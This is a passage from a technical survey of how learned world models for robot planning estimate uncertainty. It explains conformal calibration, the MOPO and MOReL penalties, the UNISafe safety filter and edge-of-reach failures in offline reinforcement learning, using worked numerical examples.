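Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) attributes the effect to simpler images receiving higher likelihoods. *Resultant* (2024) notes that this cannot explain cases where the familiar and unfamiliar images are equally complex, and considers the fundamental reasons unresolved. According to *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), generative models are still worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than discriminative models built for the purpose. The link between simplicity and likelihood is worrying for a robot because a camera pressed against a blank wall produces a very simple image, which might receive a higher likelihood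 than an ordinary view of the room.

### Can any score work everywhere?

A better score might avoid this particular failure. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any method could detect unfamiliar inputs in general. In their framework, a learner must produce a detector from examples of a familiar distribution. A fraction α of the test data comes from some unfamiliar distribution, and the learner is given neither α nor that distribution. Detection is learnable if the detector's error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of training examples grows, whichever pair of distributions the data comes from.

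Fang and colleagues prove that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can be any pair. The difficulty comes from inputs that occur in both. Suppose a robot's familiar images all show dry floors, and 20% of them show a plain grey floor. In 50% of its unfamiliar images, the floor is icy but looks the same as the plain grey one. Let α be the fraction of all images that are unfamiliar. If the detector accepts grey floors, it misclassifies a fraction 0.5α of all images. If it rejects them, it misclassifies 0.2(1 − α). Rejecting them is better only when α is above 2/7. The familiar images contain no information about α, so no number of them can determine which choice is better.

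Detection can remain unlearnable even when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Any finite set of recordings leaves gaps, and an input in a gap may be either an unfamiliar case or a familiar one that nobody happened to record. For detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable for all non-overlapping pairs of distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The journal extension, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC. Since AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, choosing a better threshold would not remove the difficulty.

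Detection is easier if a gap of known width separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a procedure that in this case amounts to nearest-neighbour distance. If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, any input within τ of a recording must be familiar. The detector accepts those inputs and rejects the rest, so it never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as recordings accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a bounded region, Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many recordings are enough. They also show that without a gap or some other restriction, detection can be impossible even for a learner that may collect as many recordings as each distribution requires. This result disproved a conjecture by Fang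 and colleagues.

These theorems concern the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because benchmark data sets have convenient properties, and many benchmarks do compare images that differ in both subject and style. A planner cannot rely on such clear differences, because it can propose actions at any distance from the recorded ones, including some too close to stand out, and an icy floor may produce exactly the same image as a dry one. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting, so an engineer has to test a score on the changes the robot is likely to meet.

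### Setting a threshold with held-out data

A score has no natural cut-off, and the 0.1-metre limit in the earlier ice example was arbitrary. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, so a threshold set for a 10% miss rate is well calibrated if outcomes exceed it about one time in ten.

Split conformal prediction finds such a threshold as follows:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and set aside n other cases for calibration.
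2. For each calibration case, compute a score s that grows with the misfit between the prediction and the outcome. A common choice is the absolute error, |y − μ(x)|, where μ(x) is the prediction and y the outcome.
3. Choose a miss rate α and compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Take the k-th smallest calibration score as the threshold q. For a new input x, report that the outcome lies within q of μ(x).

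The method assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

With 99 calibration cases and a miss rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose the new case's score is added to the other 99 and all 100 are sorted, with no ties. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up, and ties can only raise it. If the 90th smallest error is 0.12 metres and the model predicts a stopping distance of 1.0 metres, the interval runs from 0.88 to 1.12 metres.

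Lower miss rates require more data. A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 cases, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the largest score among them. A miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases. With fewer than the minimum, k is greater than n and the method can produce only an infinite interval.

The argument works for any model. A bad model has large calibration errors and so gets wide intervals. The engineer can also choose a different score, such as the absolute error divided by the ensemble's standard deviation σ. The intervals are then μ ± qσ, which are narrow where the members agree and wide where they disagree. Calibrating this score compares disagreement with actual error, which ensemble training does not do. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) explains that the guarantee holds for any score, but a score that better reflects which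 outcomes are likely gives smaller intervals.

### An average over cases

The 90% is the probability that a new case falls within its interval when both it and the calibration cases are drawn at random. The guarantee holds for any number of calibration cases, but it is an average. Suppose a robot spends 90% of its time on open floor, where every outcome falls within the interval, and 10% near walls, where every outcome falls outside it. Overall coverage is 90%, even though coverage near walls is zero. Fannjiang and colleagues stress that the guarantee does not give the probability of a miss for one particular input.

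An engineer also has only one calibration set, which may be unrepresentative by chance. With 99 independent cases per set, the threshold's long-run miss rate averages about 10% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

Coverage of each step does not guarantee the same coverage for a whole plan. If each of five predictions has a 10% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss is 41% if the misses are independent and could be as high as 50% if they are not. Even if every outcome falls within its interval, the plan may be unsafe, because an interval from 0.88 to 1.12 metres can include a wall at 1.05 metres.

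The guarantee has a different meaning when engineers apply the same method to an uncertainty score. Seo and colleagues calibrate a threshold on ensemble disagreement for a safety filter, a component that replaces dangerous actions. They have no labelled examples of unfamiliar transitions, so they calibrate only on familiar ones. The threshold therefore guarantees that familiar transitions pass at the chosen rate, but not that the filter stops any unfamiliar ones. With a 10% miss rate, even a random score would meet this guarantee, because it would pass 90% of all transitions, familiar or not.

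Successive steps of one trajectory depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable. Seo and colleagues therefore treat each whole trajectory as a single calibration case. For each one, they find the level of disagreement that, say, 95% of its steps stay below, then apply the conformal rule to these levels. With 99 trajectories and a 10% miss rate, the threshold is the 90th smallest level. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of keeping at least 95% of its steps under the threshold. The remaining 5% of steps can fall anywhere in the trajectory, including just before a collision.

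### Adapting the threshold during use

If conditions change after calibration, the threshold may be too low for the errors that follow. Adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) applies it to a world model's prediction errors and restates the method's rule and guarantee.

At step t, the method uses a working miss rate αₜ, which starts at the target α. It sets the threshold at the (1 − αₜ) quantile of past scores, so a lower αₜ means a higher threshold. After the outcome arrives, it updates

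αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. One miss and nine hits cancel out.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T steps, the total change in αₜ is γ times (αT minus the number of misses). Rearranging gives

miss rate − α = (first αₜ − last αₜ) / (γT).

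The right side shrinks as T grows, because αₜ cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once it reaches 0 or less, the method sets an infinite threshold, so the next outcome is a hit and αₜ rises. Once it reaches 1 or more, the method allows no outcome at all, so the next one is a miss and αₜ falls. The miss rate therefore differs from α by at most

(max{α, 1 − α} + γ) / (γT).

This bound does not require exchangeability and holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks. With the values above, it equals 19/T. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate must lie between 8.1% and 11.9%. After 92 steps, the average length of a TwoRoom recording, the miss rate could still be as high as 31%.

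A bound on the long-run average miss rate does not limit when the misses occur. Suppose the robot crosses 60 steps of easy floor without a miss. The working miss rate αₜ rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so the threshold drops to the 60th percentile of past errors. The robot then reaches ice. If each error exceeds the threshold, αₜ falls by 0.045 a step, and there can be nine misses in a row before the threshold becomes infinite. Nine misses in 69 steps is a rate of 13%, which is close to the target and well within the bound, but all nine happened on the ice. The easy stretch made this worse by lowering the threshold. A larger γ would speed up the reaction to the ice, but it would also make the threshold swing more in ordinary use.

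An infinite threshold satisfies the bound but doesn't help the robot, which cannot prepare for every conceivable outcome. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the threshold at a value calibrated on whole trajectories, as in the method of Seo and colleagues. With the cap, they lose part of the original guarantee. Their theorem on the miss rate assumes that the new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, which adaptive conformal inference does not require.

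The update also depends on observed outcomes, which the robot has only for the actions it took, not for the other plans its search considered. The method can detect that recent predictions were poor only after the robot has acted on them.

### When the model chooses its own test cases

Planning breaks exchangeability even if the room and the floor stay the same. Suppose an engineer calibrates on recorded actions and finds that 90% of predictions are accurate to within 0.12 metres. The planner then searches 3,000 candidate sequences. Even if the candidates resembled the recordings, about 300 would have larger errors. Because of model exploitation, the selected plan is not a random draw, and its chance of being among those 300 may be far higher than 10%. Wang and colleagues make the related point that the distribution of the planner's search determines which parts of the learned dynamics matter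 most.

Fannjiang and colleagues studied this problem in protein design. A designer measures the fitness of some proteins (their brightness, for example), trains a model on the measurements and uses the model to propose a new protein with higher predicted fitness. The training data are independent draws from one distribution, but the new protein comes from a distribution that depends on those data through the model. The relation between a protein and its fitness stays the same, because fitness does not depend on why somebody made the protein. Fannjiang and colleagues call this kind of mismatch feedback covariate shift. They mention automated driving as another example, but all their experiments are on proteins.

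Their correction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble what the designer would choose. It is simplest when the designer has enough data to keep a separate calibration set. With the model fixed, let p(x) be the density of inputs in the calibration data and p̃(x) the density of inputs the design procedure produces. Each case, including the new one, gets the ratio

v(x) = p̃(x) / p(x),

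and its weight is its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. The threshold is then the smallest score at which the accumulated weight of the calibration cases reaches 1 − α. If every ratio is 1, each of 100 cases has a weight of 1/100 and the threshold is again the 90th smallest score. But if the new input has a ratio of 25 and the 99 calibration cases have ratios that add up to 75, the new input's weight is 0.25. The calibration cases together reach only 0.75, never 0.9, and the interval is infinite. The method thus reports that the calibration data cannot support the prediction.

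When data is too scarce to split, Fannjiang and colleagues test each candidate outcome y. They add the new input with outcome y to the data, leave out one training case at a time, retrain the model and recompute the scores and ratios. They keep y if its score is no higher than the weighted threshold. Retraining matters because a slightly different data set would have led to a different model and so to different designs. The method generally requires training n + 1 models for each candidate outcome, though for some simple models n + 1 in total are enough.

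The first experiment used brightness measurements for all 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein at 13 positions. Models were trained on 96, 192 or 384 variants, and new designs were sampled with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), where a larger λ favours high predictions more strongly. For blue fluorescence, the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended (at most 92.4% of the time for a target of 90%), but they widened as λ grew. At λ = 6 with 96 or 192 training variants, many intervals spanned the entire range of brightness in the data.

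For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but above λ = 2, designs became less likely to have an interval entirely above the brightness of a known protein. The intervals therefore gave designers a reason to stop increasing λ that the predictions alone did not.

In a second experiment, on the shells of viruses used in gene therapy, Fannjiang and colleagues had over 8.5 million measured sequences and used 10,000 of them for each calibration. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every λ. Almost no intervals were infinite for λ up to 4, but more than 17% were infinite at λ = 7.

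For the guarantee to hold, the training cases must be independent draws from one distribution, and the design procedure must never choose inputs that had zero probability under it. The relation between inputs and outcomes must stay the same, and the designer must know the ratio of densities. Protein designers are well placed to meet these conditions because they often generate the training sequences at random from a known distribution and can draw designs from a formula like the one above. Where no formula exists, Fannjiang and colleagues suggest running the design procedure many times to estimate its density.

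The ratio is much harder to obtain for a robot's planner. A plan of 25 time steps contains at least 25 numbers, and the cross-entropy method narrows its samples to a small region of the space of possible plans. An engineer could rerun the search to estimate how its plans are distributed, but few recordings would lie in the same region, so the new plan would probably carry most of the weight and the interval would be infinite. If the recordings never include a push against the partition, the probability of such a push in the training data may be zero, which would leave the ratio undefined. Weighting also corrects only for changes in how inputs are chosen. If the floor freezes after calibration, the same action leads to a different outcome, and even exact ratios would give intervals for a dry floor.

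## How planners use an uncertainty signal

Planners use uncertainty estimates in three main ways: they subtract the uncertainty from a plan's predicted reward, forbid steps where it exceeds a threshold, or hand control to a backup that steers away from such steps. Researchers developed the first two for offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must find a good policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) from a fixed set of recordings. Unlike PETS, it cannot try actions and learn from its failures.

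### Subtracting a penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u is the uncertainty of the model's prediction for action a in situation s, and λ sets how heavily it counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still gives this as the generic form of the method.

Suppose λ = 1, and let a plan's u be the total over its steps. Plan A has a predicted return of 10 and a u of 4. Plan B has a predicted return of 8 and a u of 0.5. PETS would choose A, but a planner that applies the penalty would choose B, which scores 7.5 to A's 6. If the estimator wrongly gives A a u of 1, A scores 9 and the planner chooses it instead. Any estimate below 2.5 for A would have the same effect. With an estimate of 1, λ would have to exceed 4 for the planner to choose B again, and at that setting it might reject many plans that would have worked.

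The case for the penalty is a proof that the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return. Let η(π) be the return that policy π earns in the real environment and η̂(π) the return that the model predicts, with rewards t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Imagine that the first j steps happen in the model and the rest in the real environment. With j = 0 the expected return is η(π), and as j grows it approaches η̂(π). Each increase of j by one moves a single step from the real environment into the model, and the return changes only because the model may send the robot to a different next situation. Adding up these changes gives

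η̂(π) − η(π) = γ E[G(s, a)],

where E is the expected total over a rollout in the model, discounted by γᵗ. G(s, a) is the average of V(s′) under the model's prediction minus its average under the true dynamics, and V(s′) is what the policy would really earn from s′ onwards.

Nobody knows V, so Yu and colleagues bound G instead. Let d(s, a) be the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next situation, and let c be a constant, based on how large V can be, such that |G| is at most c × d. If u(s, a) is at least d(s, a) for every s and a, then setting λ = γc gives

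η(π) ≥ E[r(s, a) − λu(s, a)].

The whole argument depends on the assumption that u is never smaller than the model's error. Because the planner may choose any policy, this assumption must hold everywhere, including places with no recordings. For one fixed policy, it would only need to hold along that policy's own rollouts. In the example, if u is 1 for plan A but the error is 4, the true return may fall well below the supposed lower bound of 9.

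If the assumption holds, the policy that maximises the penalised return has a true return of at least η(π) − 2λε(π) for every policy π, where ε(π) is the total u along π's rollouts in the model. One λε(π) covers the model's possible underestimate of π's return, and the other is the penalty. The policy that produced the recordings should have a small ε, so the new policy should perform at least roughly as well.

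The bound can be very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V can be as high as 100, so c is 100 and λ is 99. A u of 0.01 means that the predicted and true probabilities of any event differ by at most one percentage point, yet the resulting penalty is 0.99, almost the maximum reward for one step. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), which summarizes the referees' opinions, mentions this looseness among the paper's limitations.

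### The penalty in practice

In practice, Yu and colleagues train an ensemble like the one in PETS and set MOPO's u to the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. They say this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they treat λ as a parameter to tune. In the variance split described earlier, their u comes from the aleatoric term and does not measure disagreement between members. On the icy floor, where each of five members predicted a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, u would be 0.05 metres and the error would be 0.5 metres.

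Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated running robots, on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Adding the uncertainty penalty raised the average score in 11 of 12 settings, though the results often varied widely between training runs. The exception was a set of recordings of a one-legged hopper that included expert runs, where MOPO scored 23.7, the same method without the penalty scored 56.0, and a network that imitated the recorded actions scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) repeats the criticism that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance even when the recordings contain it. However, scores on the hopper task depend heavily on the benchmark version and the tuning, and later comparisons list MOPO at 81.6.

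The penalty also allowed policies to depart from the recorded behaviour when the gain was large enough. Yu and colleagues used recordings of a two-legged robot running to train it to jump as well. MOPO earned a return of 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run and 2,971 without the penalty. Recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead were enough to train it to run at an angle of 30 degrees. At 45 degrees it nearly matched the best recording, and at 60 and 90 degrees it failed.

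Yu and colleagues also replaced u with other quantities. Ensemble disagreement did about as well on the standard tasks but worse on those that required new behaviour. A penalty equal to the model's actual error, which only a simulator can supply, did slightly better than most of the estimates. They took the small gap to mean that their u was a good substitute for the error.

### Forbidding uncertain steps

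*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), published at about the same time, uses a stricter method. It divides all pairs of situation and action into known and unknown. A pair is known if the engineer can guarantee that the model's predicted distribution is within a distance α of the true one. Any unknown pair sends the model to an extra state called HALT, which it never leaves and where every step gives a reward of −κ. This penalty strongly discourages a planner searching the altered model from choosing unknown pairs.

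In the earlier example, a ban with a threshold of 2 excludes plan A, whose u is 4, whatever its predicted return. A penalty would select A by 16 to 7.5 if its predicted return rose from 10 to 20. Yu and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, because a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. A ban seems preferable where one bad step could destroy the robot. Neither method helps if the estimator mistakenly assigns A a u of 1.

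Kidambi and colleagues prove a guarantee similar to MOPO's. Let R be the largest size of any reward, and set κ = R. If the model starts from the right situations, the return predicted in the altered model exceeds the true return by at most

2γRα / (1 − γ)².

With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, true returns lie between −100 and 100. An α of 0.01 allows an overestimate of up to 198, almost the full width of that range. An α of 0.0001 reduces this to about 2. Useful guarantees over long horizons therefore require extremely accurate predictions on every pair that the detector classifies as known.

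The ban also keeps the planner from finding the best policy if that policy has to pass through unknown pairs. The earlier the policy would reach them, the greater the loss. Kidambi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from recorded data can do much better.

In practice, one method trains four networks and classifies a state-action pair as unknown if the largest distance between any two predictions exceeds a tuned threshold. For the five stopping distances on ice, the largest gap is 0.2 metres, so a threshold of 0.25 metres would classify the step as known. As with the variance, any error shared by all the networks cancels out when their predictions are compared, so the test cannot detect it.

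Kidambi and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with five sets of recordings for each. It achieved the best average return in 12 of the 20 cases, while the strongest earlier method did so in 5. Without the ban, policies at first did about as well as some earlier methods, but on three of the robots performance could fall sharply after a few hundred updates, which suggests that the search had begun to exploit the model. With the ban, the return in the altered model followed the real return closely and never exceeded it by much. The method's real return also depended heavily on the recordings. For the four-legged robot, it was 3,663 with recordings of a partly trained policy and 1,001 with recordings of a random one.

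Later methods have kept the idea. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses the same construction but ends the rollout with zero reward instead of a large penalty. Ending with zero reward deters the planner only if continuing would earn a positive return.

### Steering away before it is too late

A detector that reacts when uncertainty becomes high may react too late. Suppose a robot needs 1.2 metres to stop and is rolling towards an unfamiliar patch of floor 1.0 metres ahead. Its present situation is familiar, but every available action takes it onto the patch. Avoiding the patch would have required intervening earlier.

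Seo and colleagues address this with their safety filter, UNISafe, which can oversee any other controller. It treats two kinds of state as failures. In a known failure, such as a toppled tower of blocks, a classifier ℓ(z) trained on labelled recordings gives the latent state z a negative value. The other kind is a state that the model reaches by a transition whose uncertainty u exceeds a threshold ε, calibrated by conformal prediction as described earlier. A single safety margin covers both:

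m(z, u) = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is here a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if either kind of failure has occurred.

The filter then needs to know whether the robot can still avoid a negative margin. Reachability analysis answers this with a value V that, apart from a discount used in training, satisfies

V(now) = min{m(now), best V(next) over all actions}.

V is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the margins along the safest available route are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, V is −0.1 at the first step. Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state and looks up its V. If V is above a small positive threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action that leads to the highest V. Seo and colleagues learn both V and the backup actions inside the world model, without practising failures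 on the robot.

The first test of UNISafe used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car's dynamics are simple enough to compute exactly which states are safe. Training used 1,000 runs that never entered the failure region, so the filter had to infer the danger from uncertainty alone. It recognised 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 reduced recognition of unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced recognition of safe states to 85%.

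In a harder simulation, a robot arm used camera images to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 runs, both safe and unsafe, and tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
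| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known failures and largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 38.7% |
| Known failures and variance of the members' means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
| Known failures and Jensen-Rényi divergence (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the filter based only on labelled failures. About two thirds of the prevented failures became unfinished runs rather than successes, and one run in five still failed. Measuring uncertainty by the variance of the means led to slightly fewer failures (a difference that chance could explain) but left the task unfinished much more often. When the training recordings contained only successes, the filter had to rely on uncertainty alone, treating every failure as unfamiliar, and 28% of runs failed.

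The hardware test used a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. The 720 training runs consisted of 480 successes, 90 collapses and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter that used only labelled failures. Because all the replayed sequences had caused collapses, this comparison does not measure how often UNISafe interferes with good play. In a separate demonstration, UNISafe let a human operator tilt and extract blocks but corrected erratic movements.

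Seo and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the whole system. The conformal guarantee covers only familiar transitions, and the value function and backup actions are learned approximations. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. They train the ensemble separately to reproduce the world model's transitions, so its disagreement may not match the world model's own uncertainty.

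### Acting on the worst plausible model

An ensemble contains only a few networks that fit the recordings, while the strongest theoretical argument for caution starts from a much larger set of models. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that begins with a countable, possibly infinite, set of world models and gives each a positive probability. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. To act, it selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a fraction β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across these models.

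Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first three. One policy would earn 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 under them, and another would earn 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The first policy has the higher average, but its worst case is 0.1, so the agent chooses the second. With β = 0.85, the agent would consider only the first two models and choose the first policy.

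This approach deals with the shared error that ensemble disagreement cannot detect. If no recording contains ice, the hypothesis that robots slide further on ice predicts the recordings as well as the other hypotheses do. It therefore keeps its initial probability relative to theirs, and the planner takes it into account if β is large enough. Taking the worst prediction from five trained networks would not have this effect, because the longest stopping distance they predicted was 1.1 metres and the robot took 1.5 metres to stop.

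A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs and uses them to estimate the mentor's return. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case return is zero.

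Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event in a chosen class of complexity, there is a set of models and a value of β that make it as likely as the designer wants, short of certainty, that the agent will never be the first to cause that event. The designer does not have to name the event in advance. The mentor may still cause it, and the theorem gives no protection after that.

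These results require the true environment to be one of the agent's hypotheses. Repeated observation then makes the leading models' predictions match what will happen under the agent's own behaviour. If floors are dry in every hypothesis, the worst outcome any of them predicts may be better than what happens on ice. MOPO's proof relies in the same way on the condition that u covers the model's error everywhere.

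Cohen and Hutter consider the assumption harmless if the set includes every environment whose probabilities a computer program could approximate. No practical machine could carry out the calculation with a set that large, though they hope approximations will keep some of the benefits. Too much pessimism is also a problem. They cite an experiment by Gaskett (2003) in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

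### Do the penalties follow the errors?

MOPO and MOReL raised scores, but that does not show that their uncertainty estimates found the model's mistakes. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) checked this by comparing several penalties with the model's actual error in a simulator.

They ran two tests. In the first, they trained a model on one set of recordings and measured its errors on recordings of the same robot under other policies. In the second, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty and kept the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones. They rolled these policies out in the model, then repeated every step in the simulator to measure the error. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means that ranking the predictions by penalty gives the same order as ranking them by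 error.

| Penalty | Two-legged runner, other recordings | Two-legged runner, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
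| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The first three penalties clearly correlated with the errors, and for the hopper the correlation was equally strong in both tests. For the runner it dropped by about 0.2 on the policies that exploited the model, which are the cases the penalty is meant to catch. Lu and colleagues concluded that detecting such errors needed more work. They had trained these policies without a penalty, so the search was not steered toward errors that the penalty would miss.

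A high correlation is also not enough for MOPO's proof, which requires u to be at least as large as the model's error everywhere. If u were a tenth of the error everywhere, its rank correlation with the error would be perfect, but it would still violate this bound. An engineer could fix that by multiplying λ by ten, but no choice of λ can fix a penalty that ranks predictions in the wrong order.

Lu and colleagues found that the penalties followed the model's error more closely than they followed the distance from the recordings, so a penalty could be low far from the data. Low penalties there are useful if the model generalises correctly, but dangerous if all ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Tuning also mattered, and the best settings differed greatly from those in the original papers, often combining larger penalties with longer rollouts.

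### Gains with another cause

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether the penalties corrected model errors at all. They replaced the learned model with the simulator's exact dynamics and changed nothing else. An exact model has no uncertainty, so every penalty of this kind becomes zero. If model errors had been the only problem, performance should have improved or stayed the same. The table shows D4RL scores for MOBILE, a leading penalty method at the time, and for RAVL, the alternative Sims and colleagues proposed.

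| Robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact dynamics | RAVL, exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
| Runner, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
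| Runner, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Runner, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to how these methods learn values. The methods train a network Q(s, a) to estimate the return from taking action a in situation s, using short rollouts that start from recorded situations. Each step updates Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. The rollouts stop after k steps to limit accumulated error.

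Suppose every rollout starts at position 0 on a line, the robot moves at most one position per step, and k is 5. The robot can then reach position 5 only on the last step. The value estimate for position 4 depends on the estimate for position 5, which nothing corrects because no rollout continues from there. If the network estimates the value of position 5 at 50 when the true value is 1, and there are no rewards on the way, then with γ = 0.99 the estimates for positions 4 and 0 become 49.5 and 47.5. The policy learns to head for position 5 because of this uncorrected error. Sims and colleagues call states like position 5 edge-of-reach states.

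They tested the explanation in a simple two-dimensional world with exact dynamics. The usual method failed, and its value estimates grew without limit. It succeeded when they supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states encountered. On the benchmark, they calculated that model errors could explain the inflated values only if the model had predicted rewards of around 100 million. The predicted rewards were below 10 and no larger than the true ones.

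According to Sims and colleagues, the penalties had helped by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recordings, where the dynamics are also more uncertain, so penalizing uncertain dynamics made those states less attractive. RAVL instead trains several Q networks and uses the lowest of their estimates. With a learned model and no penalty on its dynamics, RAVL came close to MOBILE on most tasks. It still relies on disagreement, but between value estimates rather than predictions of the next state.

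The success of penalties on D4RL is therefore weak evidence that they catch a world model's mistakes, though it doesn't show that they never do. With exact dynamics there were no mistakes to catch, and Sims and colleagues say that the learned models for this benchmark were unusually accurate. They expect other tasks to need both corrections. The problem does not affect every task equally, since the runner hardly suffered on two of its three sets of recordings. It also does not affect planners that score complete plans without a learned value, such as the TwoRoom planner.

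Developers have continued to penalise uncertain dynamics. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to policies for physical robots. The block-pulling experiment by Seo and colleagues also suggests that cautious value estimates are not always enough. Two of the methods tested, CQL and COMBO, lower the estimated value of unfamiliar behaviour without measuring the model's uncertainty. They failed in 33% and 41% of runs respectively, compared with 20% for UNISafe. However, neither method is RAVL, and the experiment did not isolate edge-of-reach states, so it does not show how much of UNISafe's advantage came from detecting wrong predictions.

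## Errors the signals miss when conditions change

Most of the experiments described so far tested planners in the environment that produced their recordings, but conditions change in use. A visible change, such as a repainted wall, makes the inputs look different, and an uncertainty score can rise in response. A hidden change, such as a floor freezing without looking different, leaves the inputs the same but alters what happens next. A score computed only from the input and the trained weights cannot respond to a hidden change until the robot has observed an outcome.

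### Why a hidden change leaves the score where it was

Once training has ended and the weights are fixed, any uncertainty score computed from them depends only on the model's input, which may include recent camera images, past actions and the proposed action. Suppose a dry floor and an icy floor give the model the same input. The model predicts a stopping distance of 1.0 metres on both, with the same uncertainty score. The robot stops after 1.0 metres on the dry floor but 1.5 metres on the ice, so the prediction for the ice is wrong by half a metre. Because the scores are the same, any fixed threshold accepts both predictions or rejects both.

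The argument also applies to ensemble disagreement, nearest-neighbour distance and likelihood. Better calibration does not help, because a threshold set before the floor froze also stays the same afterwards.

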